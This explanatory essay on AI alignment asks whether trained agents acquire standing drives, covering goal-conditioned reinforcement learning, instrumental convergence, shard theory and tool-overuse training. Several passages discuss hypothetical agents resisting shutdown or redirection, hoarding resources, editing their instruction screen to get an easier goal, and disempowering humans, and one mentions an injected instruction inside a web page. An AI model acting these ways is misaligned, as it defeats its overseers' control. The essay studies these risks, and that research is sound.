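Words like "tenacious" and "driven" can describe an agent that keeps retrying within a task, resists a change of task, or pursues the same goal across tasks. The workshop agent could do any one of these without the others.

Suppose an AI is trying to cross a ditch and its rope is too short. If it looks for a plank, then tries a narrower place, it is retrying within a task. Soares's argument shows that success at long and surprising tasks requires this kind of retrying, though the ability may belong to a scaffolded system rather than to the model alone. The argument does not depend on where the AI's target came from.

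Suppose the developer calls the agent away halfway across the ditch and tells it to mend the fence. Soares argues that to a system that excels at removing obstacles, a person trying to shut it down is another obstacle. This follows if the agent's target is to reach the far side whatever anyone says. But its target could be to do what the developer currently asks, in which case continuing across after the call would be a mistake. The two agents could be equally good at dealing with short ropes. Training that never interrupts a task favours neither agent, while training that often interrupts and scores only the latest instruction favours the second.

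The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar criticism when he reviewed Soares's essay. He thought its central observation was obviously true. Investors complain that AI won't pursue long-term goals by itself, and other people find the same fact reassuring, so progress for the investors is bad news for the others. But he thought the essay ignored at least three ways of avoiding disaster. An AI might want both to complete a long project and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Its developers might shape its desire to complete the project so that turning against them never looks attractive, even in unfamiliar situations. Or people might choose not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, and keep humans involved throughout. Byrnes didn't claim that any of these would be easy.

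An agent has a standing drive if it pursues something across tasks, and the difficulty of one long task does not imply that it will. The second claim would imply this, if it is right, because an agent that pursued various aims left over from training instead of its assigned target would take those aims into every new task. Without that claim, an agent could be as stubborn as Soares describes on each of a hundred tasks and carry only its skill at getting past obstacles from one to the next.

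## The view that training builds skill which serves any goal it is given

For about a decade, researchers in reinforcement learning have built agents that can apply their skills to different goals by making the goal an input. A goal-conditioned policy receives descriptions of the situation and the goal, and acts differently for different goals. The workshop agent would see the yard along with a goal such as "mend the fence" or "walk to the flag". People who hold the third view expect training on many tasks to produce similar systems, with general skills but no lasting preferences of their own, even when nobody designs them this way.

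### One estimate for every goal

Many agents choose actions using an estimate written Q(s, a), which is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) added the goal g as an input, giving Q(s, a, g), so that a single network could estimate values for many goals. The network uses the same parameters for all goals, so what it learns while pursuing one, such as how doors work, can help with another. The method also generalised to goals that the network hadn't met in training.

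Every goal has its own reward function. At the start of an attempt, the program draws a situation and a goal at random, and the goal stays the same until the attempt ends. After each action, the program moves the network's estimate towards a target:

target for Q(s, a, g) = reward under goal g + γ × highest estimate for the next situation under goal g

Here γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the fence example. Because the same g appears on both sides of the equation, value spreads backwards from a goal only to the steps that lead to that goal. This avoids the earlier error of valuing an axe at 4 points on every task. In an accurate estimate that includes the task, the axe is worth 5 points on the eighty tasks where it helps and nothing on the other twenty.

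An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal may never be rewarded if the goal is hard. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem by relabelling failed attempts. They compare the method to a hockey player who shoots to the right of the net and learns from the miss how to score in a net placed further right. Their program stores each step of an attempt with the original goal, then stores it again with a goal the agent did reach, recalculates the rewards and trains on both copies.

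Suppose an agent faces three switches, all off, and its goal is to turn them all on. It flips two before the attempt ends, so every step counts as a failure. If the program then relabels the goal as "on, on, off", the last step becomes a success and the agent has something to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this with longer rows of switches. A standard method could handle at most 13 switches, while the same method with relabelling easily handled up to 50, which have about a quadrillion possible settings. They also used relabelling to train a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up an object. The resulting policies worked on a physical robot without further training.

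Relabelling works because the goal affects which actions an agent chooses but not what those actions do. A failed attempt at one goal is therefore sound evidence about how to reach another, and much of what the agent learns is useful whatever its goal.

### Separating what happens from what matters

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, express this separation mathematically. They describe each step with a list of numbers, φ, called features. In a simple maze, φ might record whether the agent has just picked up a coin or reached the exit. A second list, w, gives the worth of each feature under the current goal. The reward for a step is φ·w, the sum of each feature multiplied by its worth.

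The agent then learns ψ, the successor features. These are the total of each feature that it can expect after an action, with later steps discounted. Because w is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = expected value of (φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …) = ψ(s, a)·w

Suppose the agent can turn left, which leads to some coins and a long route to the exit, or right, which leads straight to the exit. Let ψ be (2, 0.5) for left and (0, 0.9) for right, where the first number is for coins and the second is for the exit.

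| Action | ψ | Q if only coins matter, w = (1, 0) | Q if only the exit matters, w = (0, 1) | Q if coins are harmful, w = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Right | (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The agent turns left when only coins matter and right when only the exit matters, without any retraining or change in ψ. In the last column, the agent uses the knowledge that once led it to coins to avoid them. Barreto and colleagues compare w to the way water and food become more or less desirable to an animal as it gets thirsty or hungry.

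The separation is incomplete, because ψ depends on the policy the agent follows after its first action. The 2 for turning left is correct only if the agent goes on to collect coins. If the agent had learned ψ from a policy that always went straight to the exit, it might expect to turn back immediately, and ψ for left might be (0, 0.7). Changing w to (1, 0) would then give both directions a score of 0, even though there are coins on the left.

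Barreto and colleagues deal with this by storing ψ for several policies, applying the new w to all of them and taking the action with the highest score. If the estimates are exact, the agent does at least as well as any one of the stored policies would. They also prove a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour, and this limit loosens as the new w gets further from the nearest one it trained on. In one test, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 targets also got better at reaching 8 others. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extended the guarantees to some tasks whose rewards cannot be written exactly as weighted sums of the features.

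### Why varied goals should leave no fixed preference

These methods show that skill can serve many goals. The third view also needs a reason to expect training to produce such skill rather than a drive, and another experiment by Barreto and colleagues provides one. Their agent moved through four rooms containing three classes of object. For each of 250 tasks, the experimenters set the worth of each class at random between −1 and 1.

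An agent in this world that always preferred one class of object would gain from that preference on about half the tasks and lose about as much on the rest. Over many updates, the pushes towards and away from the preference would cancel. An agent that found out what the objects were currently worth would gain on nearly every task. When goals vary like this, training therefore favours taking the goal from the input, or working it out from recent rewards as Barreto's agent did.

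The goals also have to vary independently of the situation. If coins earned reward only in the left-hand room, an agent could learn "collect coins in the left-hand room" and ignore the goal input. It would earn full reward until someone gave it a different goal in that room.

This argument uses the same rule of thumb about consistent correlation with reward that Ngo and colleagues use for the first view. They apply it to tasks that nearly all reward getting resources, while the third view applies it to tasks that reward an object as often as they penalise it. The two views can therefore share an account of how training works and still differ on what real training tasks contain.

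Another argument is that even an agent with a single final goal would benefit from being able to change the target of its search, an ability alignment researchers call retargetability. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) describes a search process that can take many different targets. A route-finding program, for example, accepts any start and end point. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first look for a route to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same method with a different end point. Similarly, an agent that solves hard problems by splitting them up has to aim its search at one subproblem after another.

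Retargeting a search is likely to make it less efficient. A search is fast partly because of its shortcuts, and these may suit only one target. Straight-line distance is a useful guide to almost any route, but a chess program's stored knowledge of which endgames it can win would be little help if the aim were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth's argument also doesn't explain where the outermost target comes from. The search for a route to Sacramento gets its target from the search for a route to Seattle, but the target of Seattle has to come from something else, which could be an instruction or something that training stored in the agent.

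DeepMind's 2021 XLand agents, Ngo's early example of general behaviour, were a large early trial of giving agents goals as inputs. Each agent's observations included its goal, described as relations between objects and players, such as being near a yellow pyramid. After training on hundreds of thousands of generated games, the agents could make progress on many new ones, including versions of hide-and-seek. Training on varied goals gave the agents a broad skill, but also a tendency to experiment whichever goal they had.

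### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach enough different goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see everything and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the shed and then opening the latch, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy, where δ is its failure rate. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

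The proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose a latch opens on 30% of tries, and the agent must try it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent chooses its goal by pressing a red button if the latch should open at most k times, or a green button if it should open more than k times. A competent agent presses green when k is 10 and red when k is 50. It will switch at a value of k close to 30, which reveals the approximate chance that the latch will open on each try.

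Someone who repeated this for every action in every state could build a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true chance of some result, the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the latch, P is 0.3. If the agent is optimal for goals with up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.065. If it succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent, the limit rises to 0.092. At that same success rate on goals with up to 10,001 subgoals, the limit falls to 0.009. An agent that is competent at long-range goals must therefore have an accurate model of its environment, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no such model.

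They tested this on agents trained in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. He also showed that a smaller set of goals is enough. The broader idea is now familiar to people who build such systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy that only outputs actions can be seen as implicitly containing a world model.

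The theorem supports the third view's claim about shared knowledge, because an accurate model can help with any well-defined goal, including goals that never came up in training. But it takes the goal as given, so it doesn't show which goals the agent has. Richens and colleagues contrast their method, which infers a model of the environment from the agent's policy and goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from the policy and a model of the environment. They also note that the theorem shows only that the model is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

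An agent could perform perfectly by the theorem's standard and still have a standing drive, such as a drive to hold axes. Many of the theorem's goals require the agent to reach some state but set no deadline. An agent that fetched an axe first whenever this didn't interfere with its goal would reach the goal just as often as one that set off directly.

### From goal inputs to instructions

Language models receive their goals as text. A user can have the same model translate a letter, check the translation for mistakes, and argue for a tax and then against it. Richens and colleagues include instruction following in the goal-directed behaviour they want to describe. When developers reward a model for carrying out many different instructions, a fixed preference, such as one for arguing in favour of taxes, would help it on some instructions and hinder it on others. Training should therefore favour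 taking the goal from the instruction. Christiano's reply to Soares also depends on users being able to redirect the system by changing its prompt.

The comparison is imperfect because the robot experiments gave the goal as a set of coordinates in a separate input, and the program could calculate the exact reward for any goal. A language model receives its instruction in the same stream of text as everything else. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains the sentence "Send this to everyone you know", the model has to work out which words set the goal. A message full of computer code also usually comes with a request about code, so the model could learn to guess the goal from context without reading the request closely.

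The reward is also less exact. When human judges or a learned reward function score the answers, the judges' general tastes affect the score whatever the instruction was. If judges like confident answers, sounding confident will raise the reward on requests for poems, recipes and legal summaries alike. Varying the instructions then doesn't discourage a fixed preference for sounding confident.

### Goals that rarely come up

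The pressure on an agent to read the goal depends on how often reading it changes the reward. In the coin-and-exit example, an agent that always turns left scores 2 when the goal is coins and 0.5 when the goal is the exit. An agent that reads the goal scores 2 and 0.9. If each goal comes up half the time, reading the goal raises the average score by 0.2. If the exit is the goal on only 1% of attempts, the gain is only 0.004. Enough training might still reinforce such a small advantage, but a slight bias towards simpler policies could outweigh it.

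Uneven training goals also affect what an agent can do with a new goal. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) write that networks that take the task as an input generalise by interpolating between examples they have seen. This works best when the new goal lies among the old ones. Similarly, the limit that Barreto and colleagues proved is tight only when the agent has trained on a nearby goal.

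Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the mix of goals mattered when they trained a robot arm to pick up a box. At first, they couldn't teach it to do this unless half the attempts began with the box already in its grip. They later found that this was unnecessary if some target positions were on the table and others in the air. Relabelling also biases the mix, because it adds only goals that the agent has reached, and these are mostly easy ones early in training. Developers can sample rare goals more often if they know which ones are missing.

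### Means that every goal shares

The same resource can help with many different goals, even when the goals are chosen at random. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, discuss empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its environment, and observe that a person with many resources can do more than a poor one. If a workshop agent receives a thousand different goals and an axe helps with all of them, having an axe predicts reward as consistently as obeying the goal does. Varying the goals is then no reason to expect the agent to stay neutral about axes.

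A network could learn the value of an object without using the goal input. Suppose an axe is worth 5 points under every goal in training. The network can learn to add 5 points to its estimate for any situation with an axe, and use the goal only for the rest of the estimate. When it receives a new goal for which axes are useless, such as walking to the flag, it may still add the 5 points. If training had included goals for which the axe made no difference, training would have corrected the estimates for those goals, and the network would have had to use the goal input to tell the two kinds of goal apart.

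A more thorough remedy is to make the means part of the goal and vary that too. Some tasks could require the agent to finish with an axe, and others to finish empty-handed. The method of Andrychowicz and colleagues does some of this by default when any state can serve as a goal, because the agent holds an axe in some states and not in others. But a designer can easily leave something out, as the four-room experiment shows. The experimenters varied the value of all three classes of object, but every task still involved reaching the same goal region in the farthest room. If a network had received only those three values as its goal, training would not have taught it that the goal region could become worthless.

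Real tasks leave out the same kind of case. A company might tell an AI agent to negotiate a contract, plan a delivery or advertise a product, but it would rarely tell the agent to finish with less money and fewer permissions than it started with.

### When no goal is given

A goal-conditioned policy still produces an action when the goal is missing, but its training may not have constrained which action. With successor features, setting every weight in w to zero gives every action a score of zero, so the tie-breaking rule determines the action. In a single large network, a blank goal is an unfamiliar input, and the agent might do nothing or pursue the goal it met most often in training. If the network has learned that axes are worth 5 points under any goal, the agent might fetch one. Testing the agent with an empty goal input could help show which of these it does.

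In ordinary use, an agent is more often given a vague goal, or left with one it has already finished, than given no goal at all. "Tidy the yard" doesn't specify whether the agent may throw things away, and an agent left running after it has mended the fence hasn't been told what to do next. On the third view, an agent with skill but no drives would have no particular reason to act in these cases. But the argument from varied goals doesn't apply here, because the training didn't vary this input. A developer who wants the agent to wait could include training attempts with no goal and reward it for leaving everything alone.

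### Obedience as an end

If training varies every other preference, achieving whatever the input specifies still accompanies reward on every task. By the rule of thumb that the first and third views both use, this makes it a strong candidate for a final goal. An agent could come to value following instructions for its own sake, and it would then have a general goal.

The alternative is that the agent values only the current goal, which determines what its skills are used for. As long as it can't affect the goal input, this agent behaves just like one that wants to satisfy whatever goal it is shown, so watching them work from fixed instructions wouldn't reveal the difference. Suppose the workshop agent finds that it can change the screen displaying its instructions from "mend the fence" to "stand still". If it wants the fence mended, it has no reason to change the screen, but if it wants to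 satisfy whatever the screen shows, it might, because standing still is easier.

The standard training method also does not determine whether an agent called back from the ditch to the fence will obey. Because the goal stays fixed during each attempt, training on the same varied goals could produce an agent that follows the current instruction or one that keeps pursuing its first goal.

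## The view that useful means do not become general aims

An agent could learn lasting preferences in training and still have no general desire for resources. People who hold the fourth view accept that tools, money and computing power would help with many goals, but deny that agents will therefore seek them everywhere. Some are philosophers who argue that an agent will not necessarily do what would help it. Others study learning and think that reinforcement ties a motive to the situations in which acting on it led to reward.

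### From useful to sought

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of final goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. He then adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

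He illustrates the gaps with his own attitude to money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he wants his monthly pay. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek control of the world, and he thinks this is partly because most find the idea unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

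Goal Pursuit can therefore be false while Goal Realization is true, if agents would have to give up something they value more to get the useful thing. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on a further claim about how far agents will go. None of the three claims implies a standing drive, since an agent could seek power only as a means.

An AI might lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank, so many people argue that misalignment would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is too broad a term, since it would include an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

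He accepts that goals sometimes misgeneralise, and that a simple agent might come to want keys for their own sake. But he doubts that this would happen to a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, about hoarding keys and ignoring the chests they open, it called the strategy counterproductive. This answer shows that the model understood the point of the game, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do after training that rewarded it for collecting keys. An agent can understand what its developers want and still have a drive towards something else.

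Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument for power-seeking from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner and colleagues. They consider an agent that can move towards states with more or fewer options. In the shutdown state, the agent's only option is to stay shut down. They take any assignment of rewards to states and swap the rewards between states in every way the proof allows. They show that at least as many of the resulting assignments favour moving towards more options as favour moving towards fewer.

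Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though it would keep running under most rearrangements of those numbers. Whether it could easily have had different values depends on how it learned them, and the model does not include learning.

He then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The theorem now implies that agents will tend to enter Dreamland. If real agents would go there, the danger is easy to fix. If they would recognise that Dreamland is much like being shut down, then we can predict little about what they will do from the number of options.

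These objections work against anyone who reasons as if an AI's goals were chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues instead argue that training favours the goal of acquiring resources because pursuing it earns reward. Only Thorstad's doubts about misgeneralisation bear directly on that argument.

### Goals out of a hat

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* works out what an AI would probably do if its goals were chosen at random. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would work against that goal if it stopped to hoard resources.

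Gallow gives every complete outcome a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires, and draws these numbers at random, independently of one another. The expected number is the same for every outcome, and each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected value.

Under these conditions, the agent is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. If the workshop agent can only take a crowbar or leave it, the probability that it takes the crowbar is one half. Outcomes include everything that happens along the way, so the draw is as likely to produce an agent that prefers the outcome with the crowbar as one that prefers the outcome without it.

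Gallow does find three biases in more complicated decisions. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, at least if the values of all results are drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution. An act with a certain result is worth as much as that result. An act with four equally likely results is worth their average, which varies only half as much. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.

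The agent will often preserve its desires too. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Changing its desires leads to one outcome, getting *a* with the new desires. Keeping them lets it pick the better of two, getting *a* or *b* with its present desires. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.

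Finally, the agent favours acts that leave it more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others, today's prize will be the best of the ten in only one draw out of ten.

These biases are weaker than they sound. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette allows more possible later choices, so an agent with randomly drawn desires may well prefer it. A bias towards having more choices is therefore not a bias towards survival. Gallow also sees no general reason why acquiring resources would leave less to chance, and he thinks self-improvement may leave more to chance. Even desire preservation is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent doesn't act irrationally just by abandoning its goal, since it no longer has that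 goal afterwards.

In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that the place to object to his argument was the way he assigned probabilities to desires. A strong objection is that, under his assignment, learning that an agent likes one outcome with a mended fence gives no evidence about whether it likes another outcome with one. But an agent that had learned to want mended fences would like most outcomes that contained one, and an axe would help bring about many of those outcomes.

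Gallow concedes it is fair to think that an AI trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires. He sets this aside because he is answering Bostrom, whose argument rests on how little anyone can know about a superintelligence's goals. Gallow's result undermines that argument, but it can't predict what a trained agent will want. He calls for empirical work on that question.

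### Motives tied to contexts

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, started as an account of how people learn their values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates when they see a friend smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke, through a process called credit assignment. This creates a "shard", an influence on the person's decisions that is active only in some contexts.

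The theory applies to artificial networks too. According to the reference article *Shard Theory*, reward strengthens the circuits that implement a shard, which makes the shard more likely to become active again when the network receives similar inputs. Training therefore strengthens both the shard's pursuit and its link to the kind of situation in which it was rewarded.

A shard can be more flexible than a habit. For example, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes an AI whose learned computations steer it towards futures in which the trash is in the bin. But a shard differs from a conditional strategy, because it activates in situations that resemble earlier ones, whether or not pursuing its aim is useful now.

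Suppose the workshop agent has learned to get tools when it is around timber and broken fences. The developer then sends it to a flag twice, once across a yard full of timber and once across a bare salt flat. Both times, the tools are in a latched cupboard just off the path, and the agent knows they won't help it reach the flag.

| What training stored | Yard full of timber | Bare salt flat |
|---|---|---|
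| Skill that serves the given goal | The agent walks past | The agent walks past |
| A motive tied to yards | The agent opens the cupboard | The agent walks past |
| A standing drive to have tools | The agent opens the cupboard | The agent opens the cupboard |

Shard theorists therefore disagree with people who expect training to produce only skill, because they accept that an agent can learn motives of its own, which may conflict with its instructions. They also disagree with Ngo and colleagues about how broadly those motives will apply.

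Turner's example of the AI with no reason to press the button that triggers updates depends on the same mechanism. Updates strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent was already having them, so he concludes that trained agents don't generally aim at reward. He adds that selecting agents for high reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent can earn reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours agents that reach red objects just as much as agents that want reward, so high reward in training doesn't reveal what an agent wants.

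In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay concerns methods that adjust the policy directly from rewards, without a learned model of the environment. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a reader reports Gwern's broader objection that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning methods, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. PlaNet looks like an exception to Turner's claim because it predicts reward and chooses its plans based on those predictions.

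Richard Ngo described a more everyday limit on motives when he answered readers of his 2020 essay series. If putting a cup on a table somehow required world peace, he would give up on moving the cup rather than adopt world peace as a subgoal. Likewise, someone who wants a coffee doesn't usually order ten to make sure that one arrives. Ngo attributed this to how thinking works, not to safe values. People understand a goal within an ordinary context and notice when that context has changed drastically. He thought AIs might have goals like this, but he was unsure whether training would produce them by default.

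This is an analogy with human thinking, and Ngo didn't offer a mechanism that would produce the same restraint in an AI. One reader suggested that an AI that seizes power to prove a theorem might have the same goal as one that just thinks about the proof, and differ from it only in degree of agency. If so, the restraint could disappear as AIs become better planners.

### How wide a context can become

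A motive that depends on context offers little protection if almost every situation triggers it. Turner himself raises a version of this problem. He says that if an agent trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, many tasks together may reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task reinforces its own specialized skills only in a narrow context.

The same could happen with resources. Mending fences, crossing ditches and reaching high shelves may have little in common except that tools help with all of them. Training would then link getting tools to whatever else these situations share, which might be only that the agent has a task. An agent that was motivated to get tools whenever it had a task would, in practice, have a standing drive to get them.

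Turner answers that broad training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one motive that could produce them. This makes it uncertain which motive will dominate, but it doesn't show that the narrower motives will. The worry about broad training is reasonable because it follows from shard theory's own mechanism. But we can't tell from that mechanism how similar a new situation must be to earlier ones before a shard becomes active. That depends on how the network represents situations, and on whether training included enough cases in which the motive lowered the reward.

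Critics also suggest that a capable agent will reflect on its motives and make them consistent. It might notice that it wants tools in yards but not on salt flats, and decide to want them everywhere. At least one defender of shard theory accepts that many agents made of shards would eventually act like consistent maximisers of something. But critics offer little argument for the further claim that reflection would broaden the agents' motives. Wanting tools only in yards is already a consistent preference, and an agent that noticed the difference could just as well decide to stop wanting them there.

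A better argument concerns which changes an agent would accept. It comes up in the discussion of *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares's critique of a plan to train an AI that makes diamonds. A defender of the plan replies that the agent would judge any new values by the ones it already has. If it mainly chooses actions that lead to more diamonds, it will reject values that would lead to none. This fits Gallow's finding that agents often have reason to preserve their desires. But the defender assumes that the diamond shard, the agent's learned motive to make diamonds, is strong when the agent settles its values. If an agent's motives vary with its surroundings, the outcome could depend on where it is when it starts to reflect on them.

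### When a weak drive is enough

A drive might spread to every situation and still be too weak to do much harm. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to this idea, compare AIs to nation-states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may also care at least a little about the welfare of people in other states. They say it is still under investigation exactly how strong the arguments from instrumental convergence are.

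How well a competing value protects people depends on how the AI adds up the value of resources. Suppose an AI values each unit of resources at 1 point and counts human disempowerment as a loss of a million points. If every unit is worth as much as the first, the AI will leave people in control when disempowering them would gain it half a million units, but not when it would gain two million. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping". If each extra unit is worth less to the AI than the one before, the total may never reach a million points, however many units it gains. Thorstad thinks people who predict catastrophe still have to show that AIs will have values of the rapidly swamping kind.

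Marklund and colleagues show mathematically that a small error in the reward function can be enough to keep an agent at the means. In the three-state model, a faulty reward function gave the agent 5 points per step for staying at the means instead of moving on to the 100-point end. A much smaller reward would have had the same effect. When the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, staying at the means becomes the better choice once the reward for staying exceeds about 0.99 points per step, roughly a hundredth of the reward for the end. With a 10% chance of leaving, the threshold is about 9 points. A slight attraction to a means is therefore most dangerous when the real goal takes a long time to reach.

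The calculation assumes an agent that maximises the faulty reward. Turner denies that training generally produces such agents, so a shard theorist can accept the mathematics but doubt that it describes a trained network. But the same calculation applies to an agent that consistently maximises its own learned values, if those values include a small attraction to the means. Even a motive tied to one context could trap an agent at the means, because staying there keeps the motive active.

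## When a standing drive beats a conditional strategy

An agent that checks whether tools will help does extra work on every task, and the four views differ partly over whether that work is worthwhile. A small model, made up for this discussion and not taken from the literature, illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose tools add b points to the score on a share q of tasks and nothing on the rest. Collecting them lowers the score by c points on any task, and working out whether they will help lowers it by k. The table shows the average score for three rules, with b = 10, c = 1 and k = 0.3.

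| Rule | Average score | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always collect | qb − c | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Collect when useful | q(b − c) − k | 7.8 | 4.2 |

Always collecting wastes c points on the tasks where tools don't help. Checking avoids that waste but costs k. Always collecting therefore wins when:

(1 − q)c < k

At q = 0.9, the standing drive wastes an average of 0.1 points per task, which is less than the 0.3 points lost by checking. At q = 0.5, it wastes an average of 0.5 points, so checking is better. The two rules do equally well at q = 0.7.

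The inequality doesn't contain b. If tools were ten times as useful, never collecting them would be a much worse rule, but the choice between the other two rules would be the same. So we shouldn't expect a standing drive to get resources just because they are very useful. How often they are useless, and how much the agent loses by collecting them in those cases, matter more.

How useful the tools are does matter if the check is unreliable. Suppose the agent wrongly leaves the tools behind on 3% of the tasks where they would help. At q = 0.9, this loses about 0.24 points per task, nearly as much as k. If b were 100, it would lose about 2.7. Most reinforcement learning doesn't deduct points for thinking, so k mainly stands for mistakes like these, time, and any bias in training towards simpler rules.

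The best rule may also be hard for training to reach. At q = 0.5, an agent that goes from never collecting to always collecting gains 4 points, while learning to check adds only another 0.2. Training could easily produce the first improvement and stop before producing the second.

### When collecting costs almost nothing

Language models that can call tools are the closest real case. Many developers train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive a rule for when a call is worthwhile:

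gain in the chance of a correct answer > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ is the weight training puts on cost. If training rewards only the final answer, λ is zero, and raising the chance of a correct answer by one in ten thousand justifies a call.

Zeng and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. When they rewarded only correctness, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers, but gave full reward to correct answers that used the fewest calls. Across three tests, the average fell from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. A 32-billion-parameter model went from 2.8 rounds to 1.1 and became slightly more accurate.

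The cut was proportionally larger on easier problems. The smaller model went from 2.2 rounds to 0.3 on school arithmetic problems, and from 8.6 to 2.5 on the 2025 problems from a hard mathematics competition. Calling an interpreter gives the model nothing to keep, so this is not hoarding, but it shows that a small penalty can undo a tendency that training has already instilled.

### Penalties that hit the right tasks

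A developer could raise c by deducting points whenever the agent collects tools, or only when it collects them needlessly. With q = 0.9 and a 3-point penalty on all collecting, an agent that always collects earns 5.0 points, and one that first checks whether tools are useful earns 5.1. If the penalty applies only to needless collecting, they earn 7.7 and 7.8. The agent that checks leads by 0.1 points in both cases. But a 9-point penalty on all collecting would make never collecting the best rule, while the same penalty on needless collecting would still leave the agent that checks with 7.8.

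To penalise only needless use, the developer has to know which tasks those are, and an agent that always uses tools never shows that it could do without them. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, deal with this by disabling tools in at least 2 of every 16 attempts at a question. They then adjust the reward according to how hard the question is for the model:

adjusted reward = (d + (1 − d)ε) × original reward

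The difficulty d is the share of attempts that fail. The factor ε is 1 for an attempt with no needless calls and shrinks as the number of needless calls grows. Suppose an attempt gets the right answer but makes enough needless calls to lower ε to 0.5. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeed, d is 0.25 and the attempt keeps 62.5% of its reward. If only 4 succeed, d is 0.75 and it keeps 87.5%.

The results are mixed. On questions that need searching, a 7-billion-parameter model made 2.08 calls on average, against 2.87 after a standard training method, and its answers were better. On maths it made 0.99 calls, against 0.96 after the standard method. Before any of this training, the model could solve 90% of the school arithmetic problems without tools, yet afterwards it still made about one call per problem. Zeng and colleagues' uniform penalty did more to stop needless calls in arithmetic. Chen and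 colleagues worry that a uniform penalty also suppresses useful calls, but the only sign of harm was a drop from 40% to 36% on one of Zeng and colleagues' three tests. The two teams trained different models with different data, so this is not a clean comparison.

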